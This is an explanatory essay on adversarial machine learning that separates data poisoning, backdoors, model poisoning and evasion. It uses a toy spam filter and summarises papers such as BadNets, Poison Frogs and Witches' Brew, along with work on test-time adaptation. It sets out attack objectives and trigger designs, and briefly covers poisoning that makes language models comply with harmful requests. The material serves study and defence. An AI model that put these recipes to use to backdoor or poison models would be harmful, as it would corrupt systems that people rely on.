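# Data Poisoning, Backdoors, Model Poisoning and Evasion Attacks: How They Differ and Where They Overlap

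## How models are trained and used, and where attackers interfere

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Four terms for attacks recur in its literature: data poisoning, backdoors, model poisoning and evasion. A single attack can fall under two or three of these terms, though they are often listed as if they were mutually exclusive, and some attacks on language models fit none of them well. Knowing how engineers build and use a model helps explain why.

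### Data, loss and weights

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine what the model outputs for a given input, such as "spam" for an email or "stop sign" for a photograph. Programmers usually collect a dataset of examples and run a training procedure that sets the weights to fit them. Most research on these attacks concerns supervised learning, in which each example has a label, the output the model should give for it.

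A toy mail filter illustrates the whole process. It scores each message by counting the words that are typical of spam. Its dataset holds three messages labeled "legitimate", which score 1, 2 and 3, and three labeled "spam", which score 7, 8 and 9. The filter stores the average score of each group, 2 for legitimate mail and 8 for spam. These two averages are its weights. It places its threshold midway between them, at 5, and sends any message that scores 5 or more to the spam folder.

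Taking an average may look too simple to count as training, but it is where training ends up under a common measure of error. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its examples. Let the filter represent legitimate mail by a single number *m*, and let the loss be the sum of the squared gaps between *m* and the three scores:

loss(*m*) = (1 − *m*)² + (2 − *m*)² + (3 − *m*)²

The loss is 14 at *m* = 0 and reaches its minimum, 2, at *m* = 2, which is the average. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) relied on the same fact to analyse an attack on a simple anomaly detector centred on the mean of its training data.

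This can be solved on paper when there is only one weight to find, but with millions, a computer has to search, using the gradient as a guide. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. For the filter it is 6*m* − 12, which is −12 at *m* = 0, so raising *m* from there lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its gradient. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, *m* goes from 0 to 1.2, then 1.68, then about 1.87, and eventually settles at 2.

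Neural networks work the same way with far more weights. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds some further learned numbers and applies a fixed non-linear function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal of training as finding the parameters Θ that minimise

Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

where x_i is a training input, z_i its label, F_Θ(x_i) the network's output and L the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so engineers use costly approximate methods. For the image classifiers of 2017 that often meant weeks of computation, which is why many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model.

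Training is open to attack because the formula adds up the loss over all the examples and has no term for who supplied them.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

After training, people use the model on new inputs, a stage called inference (also test time or deployment time). The filter passes a new message with a score of 4 and blocks one with a score of 6. Neither message changes the stored averages.

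Models are often fine-tuned before everyday use, which means training continues from the existing weights on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. If a sales office fine-tuned the toy filter on its own legitimate mail, which scores 3, 4 and 5, the legitimate average would move from 2 to 4 and the threshold from 5 to 6. The spam average would stay at 8, the value inherited from whoever trained the original. Fine-tuning belongs to training time because it changes weights, but it also passes on whatever the earlier training left in the weights it does not change.

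Large language models go through several such rounds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence. In pre-training, the model adjusts its weights to predict the next piece of text across a vast quantity of internet data, so the text itself serves as the labels. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers, and after that on human judgements of which answers are better. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the applications. At inference time, an application may also fetch documents from a database or the web and add them to the model's input alongside the user's question, which affects the output without changing the weights.

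Training and use overlap when a system keeps learning after it is deployed. Barreno and colleagues call such a system an online learner and point out that it gives an attacker repeated chances to shape its behaviour. The standard example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down within a day, after users had taught it to produce offensive statements. Similarly, if the toy filter recomputed its averages every night from the day's mail, each message it classified during the day would become a training example that night.

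### Points of entry

An attacker can interfere with the toy filter in several ways. They can send messages that will end up in the dataset and raise or lower an average. They can break into the computer and overwrite the stored averages. Or they can leave the filter alone and reword a spam message until it scores below 5.

An attacker can poison a model without controlling much of its training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real statistical spam filter, useless.

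What an attacker can tamper with depends on who trains the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three arrangements. A user may train a model from scratch on data from outside sources, which an attacker could have tampered with. A user may fine-tune a downloaded model, in which case the attacker could have tampered with the data, the model or both. Or a user may have an outside firm do all the training, and then can check little about the finished model except its accuracy on held-out examples.

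Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. For models that classify or predict, the list covers control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at inference time and the source code, as well as the ability to query the model. They also record whether the attacker can choose the labels on poisoned examples. A spammer, for example, can send any message, but the recipients decide what to mark as spam. For generative models, the list includes control of outside resources, such as web pages, that a system takes in while running.

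### Where the names come from

Spam filters were the first targets. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its beginning to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past simple filters while keeping the message readable. The terms for different kinds of attack were added piecemeal in later years, usually when someone found an attack that the existing terms did not cover.

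Barreno and colleagues made the first broad division of attacks in 2006. A *causative* attack alters training by influencing the training data, while an *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and works by other means, such as probing the finished system. In their running example, a program that watches a network for intrusions, a causative attacker corrupts what the program learns, and an exploratory attacker looks for an intrusion that it already misses. Neither term covered an attacker who tampers with the model's weights directly.

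The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" gradually replaced "causative" and "exploratory". In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, defined poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. They attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, trained on 100 images of handwritten digits. In the runs they showed, one crafted image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, studied an attacker who can change only the inputs to a trained classifier, not its training data. Biggio and Roli equate causative attacks with poisoning and exploratory attacks with evasion. The match is loose, since exploratory attacks in the 2006 sense also included probing a system just to learn about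 it.

Gu and colleagues introduced the term "backdoor" to the literature on neural networks in 2017. They described a network that performs well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property, the "backdoor trigger", chosen by the attacker. In their best-known example, the network classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

The term "model poisoning" followed in 2018, from work on federated learning, in which many participants train on their own private data and send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, considered a participant who poisons the updates instead of the data, since the data never reach the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, say that they introduced model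 poisoning and that the Bhagoji paper appeared several months after an early draft of theirs. Bhagoji and colleagues describe the two efforts as concurrent and independent.

Even specialists can misclassify an attack. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988, but Barreno and colleagues describe that work as a study of maliciously chosen errors in *training* data, which would make it a precursor to poisoning.

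### Working definitions

NIST wrote its report partly to settle the terminology, and its definitions are precise enough to use. The glossary covers every term below except evasion, which the report defines in its main text.

| Term | Meaning in the NIST report |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoning attack | Interference with a model during its training stage, for example through malicious data or changes to the training process |
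| Data poisoning | A poisoning attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data |
| Model poisoning | A poisoning attack that works through control of the model's parameters |
| Backdoor poisoning attack | A poisoning attack that makes a model behave as the adversary chooses when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger |
| Evasion attack | Modification of inputs to a deployed model so that its predictions change, typically while the inputs stay close to the originals |
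| Adversarial example | The modified input that an evasion attack produces |

The entry for model poisoning is narrower than the report's own use of the term, which also includes suppliers who add malicious code to a model. The wider sense, covering weights, code and updates, is more useful because an attacker can use any of the three to change a model without supplying training examples.

### Why the names overlap

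The terms in the table describe different aspects of an attack. "Evasion" describes when the attacker acts, which is after training, on the inputs. "Data poisoning" and "model poisoning" are named for what the attacker alters. "Backdoor" describes how the resulting model behaves, however it came to behave that way. A backdoor attack can therefore also be a data poisoning or model poisoning attack.

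Backdoor attacks have overlapped with data poisoning and model poisoning from the start. The attacker in *BadNets* could add mislabelled training examples, change settings such as the size of the gradient steps, or set the weights by hand. The first method is data poisoning and the last is model poisoning, but both give the user a backdoored network. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their backdoor by submitting a manipulated model update, so their attack was both a backdoor attack and model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues allow for this overlap in their scheme, where model poisoning may produce a backdoor or may instead cause errors on a few chosen inputs that carry no trigger.

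Cinà and colleagues draw the boundaries differently. They treat backdoor attacks as one of three categories of data poisoning, and they also count control over the learning process as data poisoning. Under this definition, a firm that trains a model for a client and plants a backdoor in it commits data poisoning, even if it never alters a training example. The definition suits a survey of training-time attacks, but it hides a difference that matters to defenders. Inspecting the dataset can expose bad examples, but it can't reveal weights that someone changed by hand.

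Evasion attacks alter inputs at inference time and leave training alone. Many backdoor attacks also require the attacker to alter an input at inference time, to add the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in their classification of attacks on predictive models that need control of both training data and inputs. Someone who sees only an altered stop sign and the network's wrong answer cannot tell whether the network itself was tampered with.

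Sorting an attack by name alone therefore leaves out too much. Four questions bring out the facts that the names leave mixed together:

1. **When does the attacker act?** The choice is between training time, which includes fine-tuning, and inference time. For a system that retrains on its own traffic, a message belongs to training time if it does its damage by entering the training data.
2. **What does the attacker alter?** It could be training examples or their labels, the model's code or weights, an update sent to a server, the input itself, or a document that the system looks up.
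3. **Do the weights change?** A false document in a training set can change them. The same document in a database that a language model consults at inference time cannot, though both may lead to the same wrong answer.
4. **Must the input carry a trigger?** If so, the attack is a backdoor, and tests on ordinary inputs will probably miss it. If not, the planted error can strike an input that nobody has tampered with.

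## Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

Researchers write both evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems in which the attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. The model's weights stay fixed during an evasion attack, but in a poisoning attack they change in response to what the attacker does.

### Evasion as a search over inputs

An engineer who trains a model holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who evades the model holds the weights fixed and adjusts one input to raise the loss:

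maximise L(F_Θ(x + δ), z) over all δ in S

Here x is the original input, z is its correct label and δ is the change to the input, which is the only thing the attacker chooses. S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as edits to a photograph that are too faint for a person to notice, or edits to a malicious program that leave it able to run. As in the training formula, Θ stands for the weights, F_Θ for the model's output and L for the loss.

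Suppose a spam message scores 7 in the toy mail filter, whose threshold is 5, and the loss is 1 if the filter sorts the message wrongly and 0 if not. The spammer can replace up to three typical spam words before the sales pitch stops making sense. Replacing two lowers the score to 5, which still counts as spam. Replacing three lowers it to 4, so the filter delivers the message and the loss is 1. The stored averages are still 2 and 8, so the next spam message that scores 7 still goes to the spam folder.

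An image can be changed in too many ways to try them all, so attackers use the gradient again, this time with respect to the input. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back to the nearest point in S whenever a step leaves S.

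This kind of search finds attacks that people miss. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files, published in 2013, whose designers tried to fool it with the most aggressive disguise they could think of. The disguise worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and the designers suspected that the detector's complicated non-linear formula protected it. Biggio's group then evaded non-linear classifiers by following their gradients, and later work did the same to PDF detectors.

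The change to an input does not have to be small. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally altered, since a real attacker wants a confident error and will use whatever changes are available. In 2005, spammers began putting their whole message inside an attached picture, so text filters had no text to analyze. Real attackers also often don't use mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had flagged as uncertain. Attackers had made these examples by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

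### Poisoning as a search over training data

A poisoning attacker cannot treat the weights as fixed, because the point of the attack is to move them. For an attacker who works through the data, the problem has two levels:

maximise A(Θ(D′)) over all D′ in R,

where Θ(D′) is the Θ that minimises Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i) over the examples (x_i, z_i) in D′

D′ is the training set after the attacker has interfered with it, and R is the set of training sets the attacker could produce. The second line describes ordinary training, where x_i and z_i are the inputs and labels in D′, and Θ(D′) is the weights that training produces. A measures how well a model with those weights achieves the attacker's aim. For example, A can be the average loss on clean new inputs if the attacker wants general failure, or the model's confidence in a particular mistake if the attacker wants to cause that mistake.

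Suppose a spammer can add three messages to the mail filter's training set and have them labelled "legitimate", perhaps by sending them to mailboxes the spammer owns and marking them "not spam" there. Each scores 8. The filter now fits its legitimate average *m* to six messages:

loss(*m*) = (1 − *m*)² + (2 − *m*)² + (3 − *m*)² + 3(8 − *m*)²

The gradient is 12*m* − 60, so the minimum has moved from 2 to 5. The spam average is still 8, so the threshold midway between the two rises from 5 to 6.5. A spam message that scores 6 now gets through without any rewording. This is triggerless poisoning, in which nobody has to alter the input at inference time.

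The spammer can get the same result without false labels by sending three blatant spam messages that score 14. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, which raises the spam average from 8 to 11. The legitimate average stays at 2, so the threshold is again 6.5.

Poisoning helps every sender whose spam scores between 5 and 6.5, while the rewritten message helped only its author. Poisoning can also take more work. To get an unaltered message that scores 7 past the filter, the spammer would have to plant seven false examples scoring 8, because six raise the threshold only to exactly 7. The spammer can also combine the two attacks: after planting three false examples, he has to replace only one word in that message instead of three.

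The two-level problem is much harder to solve for a neural network than for the toy filter. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, point out that a single step of the attacker's search would require working back through the victim's entire training run. Attackers therefore have to approximate, and one approximation tried in the paper makes poisoning look a lot like evasion.

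### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They froze this "crafting" network and used projected gradient descent to perturb every training image to raise the network's loss on it, as an evasion attacker would. They changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The images kept their original labels, and a perturbed picture of a dog still looked like a dog.

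They then trained new networks from scratch on the perturbed images. One type of network reached 6.25% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.56% after normal training and the 10% that guessing would give. Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%. The poisons also worked on four other network designs, although the attackers had crafted them with just one.

The explanation is that, to make a network see a cat in a picture of a dog, the attack adds faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", and later classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this by giving each perturbed image the wrong label that the network used to craft the perturbations had assigned to it. Training on these labels raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

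The poisoned network correctly classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images but only about 6% of the clean originals, so the originals had in effect become adversarial examples.

This is still poisoning. The evasion formula describes how Fowl and colleagues made the images, but the fixed weights in it belong to the crafting network, which is not the target. The victim's weights result from training on the images, and the victim then fails on unmodified inputs. Timing and weights lead to the same classification here, as long as both criteria are applied to the victim and not to the crafting network.

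The result depends on poisoning nearly all the training images. When Fowl and colleagues left 10% of the images clean, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% it got from those clean images alone. With 80% clean, the poisons made almost no difference. The attack makes the poisoned images of little use for training but does little damage to a model that also has clean data. It would not suit a spammer who controls 1% of a filter's training mail, but it suits the use Fowl and colleagues have in mind, in which a social media company perturbs its users' photographs so that nobody can profit from scraping them.

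### An evasion defence that works against some poisoning

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. At each training step, the engineer perturbs the current examples to raise the loss as much as possible within some distance ε, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. This trains the model to give the right answer on inputs within ε of each example.

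Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that this also protects against poisoning of the kind Fowl and colleagues studied, in which the attacker slightly perturbs training examples and leaves their correct labels alone. Their main theorem is an inequality:

R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂)

D is the clean data, D̂ is the poisoned data and f is any model. R_nat is the model's average loss on the examples as given. R_adv is its average loss when each example is moved to the point within distance ε where the loss is highest. The inequality holds whenever the attacker has moved each example by no more than ε, because the original then lies within ε of the poisoned example, and the highest loss within that distance is at least as high as the loss on the original. A defender who lowers this worst-case loss on the poisoned data therefore also limits the loss on the clean data,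 without ever seeing the clean data.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations made in the same way as for evasion. A network trained normally on the poisoned images reached 15.70% accuracy on clean test images, and one trained adversarially reached 84.18%. On clean training images, adversarial training gave 85.18% and normal training 94.62%, so most of the remaining loss came from adversarial training itself rather than the poison. The defence worked similarly well against five other attacks. Fowl and colleagues got 83.01% with it against their own poisons, while none of the other six defences they tried got above 25%.

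A simplified model in the same paper shows why one defence can cover both attacks. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and *d* weak features, which average only +η and −η. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can reverse all the weak features while hardly affecting the strong one. The best classifier for the poisoned data gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature −η. Its average score on a clean example from the first class is therefore 1 − *d*η². With η = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features, this is zero, and the classifier does no better than chance. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature alone.

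Evasion also exploits weak features, but it reverses them in the input instead of the training data. The two attacks can therefore exploit the same weakness and be countered by the same defence. The distinction between them is based on how they reach the model, so it is a poor guide to which defences will work.

The overlap is also partial. The theorem covers small displacements of correctly labelled examples, so it doesn't cover the three false messages planted in the mail filter's training data. One could treat them as legitimate messages that the spammer moved from a score of 3 or less up to 8, but then ε would have to be at least 5. A shift that large could give a spam message scoring 8 the same score as a legitimate one scoring 3, so no filter could reliably sort both correctly. Tao and colleagues also cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger.

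### Systems that learn after release

Definitions that divide attacks into "training stage" and "deployment stage" work poorly for systems that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning, and in all three the attackers acted after release and relied on the system to keep updating. One targeted the chatbot Tay. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through. In the third, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal detection service would misclassify that family.

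If attacks were classified by whether they happen before or after deployment, all three would count as attacks on deployed models, alongside evasion. This would group the Gmail campaign with the rewritten spam message and separate it from an identical campaign carried out a month before launch, even though the two campaigns would involve the same emails, damage and repair. Retraining on clean data would undo the Gmail damage but would not specifically help against a cleverly worded message.

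The change in weights is a better criterion, but it needs care with online learners, because any input may change their weights a little. Suppose the mail filter retrains every night, using its own classifications as labels. On Monday a spammer rewrites a message to lower its score from 7 to 4, and the filter delivers it. That night the message is added to the legitimate group, which raises the group's average from 2 to 2.5 and the threshold from 5 to 5.25. On Tuesday the filter delivers a spam message that scores 5, which it would have blocked on Monday.

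The same email evaded the filter on Monday and poisoned it for Tuesday. Rerunning the attack with the weights frozen separates the two effects. Monday's message still gets through, so its delivery was evasion, while Tuesday's is blocked, so its delivery depended on poisoning. An attacker could repeat this, each time sending a message just under the latest threshold. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack on systems that watch industrial plants for intrusions. Operators retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings to allow for gradual changes in the plant, and an attacker can feed in false readings until the detector accepts a real attack as normal.

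Tay is a less clear case of poisoning than its reputation suggests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) says that users reportedly produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written. A chatbot with frozen weights would have repeated them too, so poisoning did not cause those tweets. Tay composed other offensive replies itself, and learning from users is a plausible cause. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not describe the vulnerability, so outsiders cannot say how much of the episode was poisoning.

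Timing still matters to a defender, who can inspect a fixed dataset at leisure before training but has to screen messages to an online learner as they arrive. This is a reason to record when an attack took place, but the timing need not determine the attack's category.

### Models that adapt to the inputs they are judging

Test-time adaptation shortens the gap between training a model and using it from overnight to a fraction of a second. Suppose a network trained on clear photographs has to classify pictures taken in fog. The operator lets the network adjust to each incoming batch of unlabelled pictures before it classifies that batch. This usually improves accuracy on the foggy pictures, but the prediction for one picture now depends on the others in the batch, some of which may come from an attacker.

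Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) were the first to exploit this, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They tested six adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, fog and other corruptions, in batches of 200. By planting 10 malicious images in a batch, they made the network assign a label of their choice to someone else's unaltered image in at least 92.8% of trials for all six methods. When they instead tried to raise the error rate on everyone else's images, 20 malicious images increased it from 48% to 79% for one of the methods.

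They write the attack as a two-level problem like the one for poisoning, with the model's adaptation to the batch in place of training. But they distinguish it from evasion attacks, because the attacker doesn't perturb the input that the model gets wrong, and from data poisoning, because the attacker has no access to the training set.

This case is hard to classify because adaptation can change two different things. Some methods update part of the network's weights by gradient descent, using a loss that needs no labels, such as one that rewards confident predictions. If malicious images harm other people's results through those updates, the attack is poisoning by any reasonable definition, even though no labels are involved.

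The other, less familiar change affects layers, found in many image networks, that rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. These statistics normally come from the training data, but most adaptation methods recompute them from the current batch. Wu and colleagues mainly exploited this recomputation. Against a method that only recomputed the statistics, 10 malicious images succeeded in 99.47% of trials, more often than against the methods that also updated weights.

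A variant of the mail filter works the same way. Suppose it stores no threshold and instead blocks any message that scores at least the average of its batch. In a batch with scores of 2, 3, 7 and 8, the average is 5, so the filter blocks the message that scored 7. If an attacker adds a message that scores 20, the average rises to 8 and the 7 gets through. The filter computes a new average for each batch, so the attack doesn't affect later batches.

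Whether this is poisoning depends on whether the statistics count as weights. I think they should, because they are numbers inside the model that training normally sets and that help determine every output. Wu and colleagues include them among the model's parameters. The frozen-weights test supports this classification. If the statistics stay at their training values and nothing else adapts, each image is predicted independently and the malicious images can't affect the predictions for others. Partly keeping the training statistics works as a defence. Wu and colleagues blended the two sets of statistics, giving the training values a weight of 0.6, and started from adversarially trained networks. Together these measures cut the success rate of 20 malicious images from 100% to about 20%.

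The attack is therefore poisoning, though its effects may last only one batch. Someone who reserves "poisoning" for lasting damage could reasonably object, since there is nothing to repair afterwards. But "evasion" would be a worse label, because defenders would then look for tampering in the misclassified image, which was not altered.

Wu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who knows the model's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) calls real-time access to the weights overly optimistic, since they keep changing, and argues for assuming attackers who know less. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) assume an attacker who knows only the originally released model and cannot see other users' inputs. Their malicious inputs made a clean model misclassify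 only the images in the batch that carried a chosen trigger, with a success rate of around 90%, while its other predictions looked normal. They stress that the attack "operates strictly at test time", unlike a standard backdoor. The attack does take place at test time, but it still works by changing the model, and it works only when the attacker's inputs share a batch with the victim's.

Language models can also adapt while in use. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) sent the same messages to chat models with frozen weights and to copies that updated their weights during the conversation. The updating copies complied with harmful requests more often.

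The literature has no settled names for these attacks. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) uses "test-time poisoning" for malicious inputs that steer a model's adaptation after release. Because they change the model's weights, these are attacks on training. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses the same phrase for tampering with a language model's prompts, worked examples or system instructions. These attacks, like planting a false document for the model to look up, work just as well on a frozen model, so by the same criterion they are attacks on inputs.

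## Poisoning with and without a trigger

An attacker who poisons a model changes its weights. This can make the model worse at everything, wrong about one particular input, or wrong about any input that carries a mark the attacker has chosen.

### Three effects of poisoned data

Cinà and colleagues call attacks with these effects indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues use "availability poisoning" instead of "indiscriminate", because a model that is wrong often enough is as useless as one that is unavailable. One of their early examples is the attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attackers filled spam with words that are common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, labelled as spam, the filter associated those words with spam and blocked legitimate mail.

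Vassilev and colleagues say that routine performance measures usually reveal a general loss of accuracy. But targeted and backdoor poisoning leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so developers can test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) groups indiscriminate and targeted poisoning together as "training-only attacks", which need no access to inputs after release, and treats backdoors separately as attacks on both training and testing. Its main division is by what the attacker has to do, whereas Cinà and colleagues divide attacks by the damage they cause. The two approaches usually give the same result, since someone normally has to put the trigger into the input, but they differ for attacks whose trigger appears in inputs without anyone adding it.

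### A rare token in the mail filter

The toy mail filter can have a backdoor if it looks at one more thing. Let *t* be 1 if a message contains a certain rare string, such as "qzx7", and 0 if it does not. The filter keeps its threshold of 5 and learns one new weight, *c*. It flags a message as spam when

score − *c* × *t* > 5

(To keep the numbers round, a message at exactly 5 now gets through.) No message in the clean training data contains the token, so *c* doesn't affect the loss and stays at its starting value of 0.

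The attacker now adds three spam messages that contain the token, score 7, 8 and 9, and are labelled "legitimate". To classify the message that scores 9 as legitimate, the filter needs 9 − *c* ≤ 5, so *c* must be at least 4. With *c* = 4, any spam message that scores up to 9 gets through if its sender includes the token. For a message without the token, *t* is 0, so *c* has no effect and the filter classifies the message as before. A test on ordinary mail therefore gives the same accuracy as before the attack.

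Without the token, the same three messages would raise the threshold to 6.5 for every sender, as the false examples did in the earlier attack on this filter. A test on ordinary mail could then reveal the problem.

The backdoor depends on the token being rare. Suppose the clean data include one correctly labeled spam message that contains the token and scores 6. The filter then needs 6 − *c* > 5, so *c* must be below 1, and no value of *c* fits all the examples.

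### BadNets

Gu and colleagues first considered a simple backdoored system in which one network classifies the image, a second checks for the trigger, and a final step overrides the first network's answer if the second detects it. In their scenario, though, the user decides the network's design, so the attacker can't add parts. They wanted to know whether an ordinary network could do both jobs with the weights it already has.

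They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network that normally reads 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and changed their labels. In one version of the attack, every copy got the label of the next digit, so a 3 became a 4. Then they trained the network on both the originals and the copies.

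The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time. Some of its first-layer filters, which are small patterns that the network matches against each part of the image, had specialised in detecting the trigger.

The traffic sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of US signs and three Post-it-sized stickers, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, depending on the sticker. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network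 classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Fine-tuning weakened a backdoor of this kind but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. It then correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A network without the backdoor, fine-tuned the same way, correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

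### Errors on one unaltered input

An attacker can't always add a trigger to the input they want misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages but can send emails that end up in the filter's training data.

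If the attacker controls the labels, this is easy. They add the target input to the training data with the wrong label, and the network memorises it. Shafahi and colleagues studied the harder case in which someone else labels the data correctly. They choose a target image, such as a fish that the network should mistake for a dog, and a base image of a dog. They then search for an image *x* that minimises

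‖f(*x*) − f(x_target)‖² + β‖*x* − x_base‖²

Here f(*x*) is the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer, which serves as its internal description of the picture. The first term moves that description towards the fish's. The second keeps the picture looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person labels the resulting image "dog". When the network retrains, it has to shift the border between the classes so that this image falls on the dog side. The real fish has almost the same description, so it ends up on the dog side too.

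They first tried this on a large pretrained network and retrained only its final layer, using 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit the poisoned image exactly.

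One poisoned image was no longer enough when every layer of a smaller network was retrained. The network adjusted its early layers until its internal representation of the poisoned frog image resembled a frog's again, and it still classified the target airplane as an airplane. The attack worked more often with 50 poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. It then succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. With airplane targets and frog poisons, it succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% of the time on the airplanes that the network was least sure about before the attack.

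That smaller network still began from pretrained weights. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch. They applied the Poison Frogs objective to an 18-layer network, altering 1% of the training images, and succeeded in 1.25% of trials. Their own method succeeded in 90%.

Their method imitates the effect of a false label. If the target were in the training data with the wrong label z_false, each training step would partly follow the gradient of the loss on that example. Geiping and colleagues make small changes Δ_i to P correctly labelled images so that, as nearly as possible,

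∇L(F_Θ(x_target), z_false) ≈ (1/P) Σ ∇L(F_Θ(x_i + Δ_i), z_i)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The left side is the push that the false example would give. The right side is the average push from the poisoned images.

The mail filter shows how correctly labeled examples can do this. When its legitimate average *m* is 2, a spam message that scores 8 but is labeled "legitimate" contributes a gradient of 2 × (2 − 8) = −12. Three legitimate messages that score 4 contribute −4 each, also −12 in total, so the filter's next step is the same in either case. The match gets worse as training continues. At *m* = 3, the mislabeled message contributes −10 and the three legitimate ones contribute −6 in total. Matching the gradients at every stage of a neural network's training is infeasible, so Geiping and colleagues match only their direction, on a single network that has already finished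 training. The resulting examples carry over well enough to new networks.

The researchers altered 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. An 18-layer network trained from scratch on the altered set misclassified the target 80% of the time. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The attack worked less well when the attacker guessed the victim's network design wrong. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark, poisons crafted on one design succeeded 45% of the time against that design and 8% against the older VGG11. Crafting them on a mixture of designs raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

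In both papers, the attacker must have the target input before training starts. Geiping and colleagues imagine someone who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. A different bag would require new poison and a newly trained scanner. The BadNets attacker can choose which stop sign to attack after the model is released, but must then put a sticker on it.

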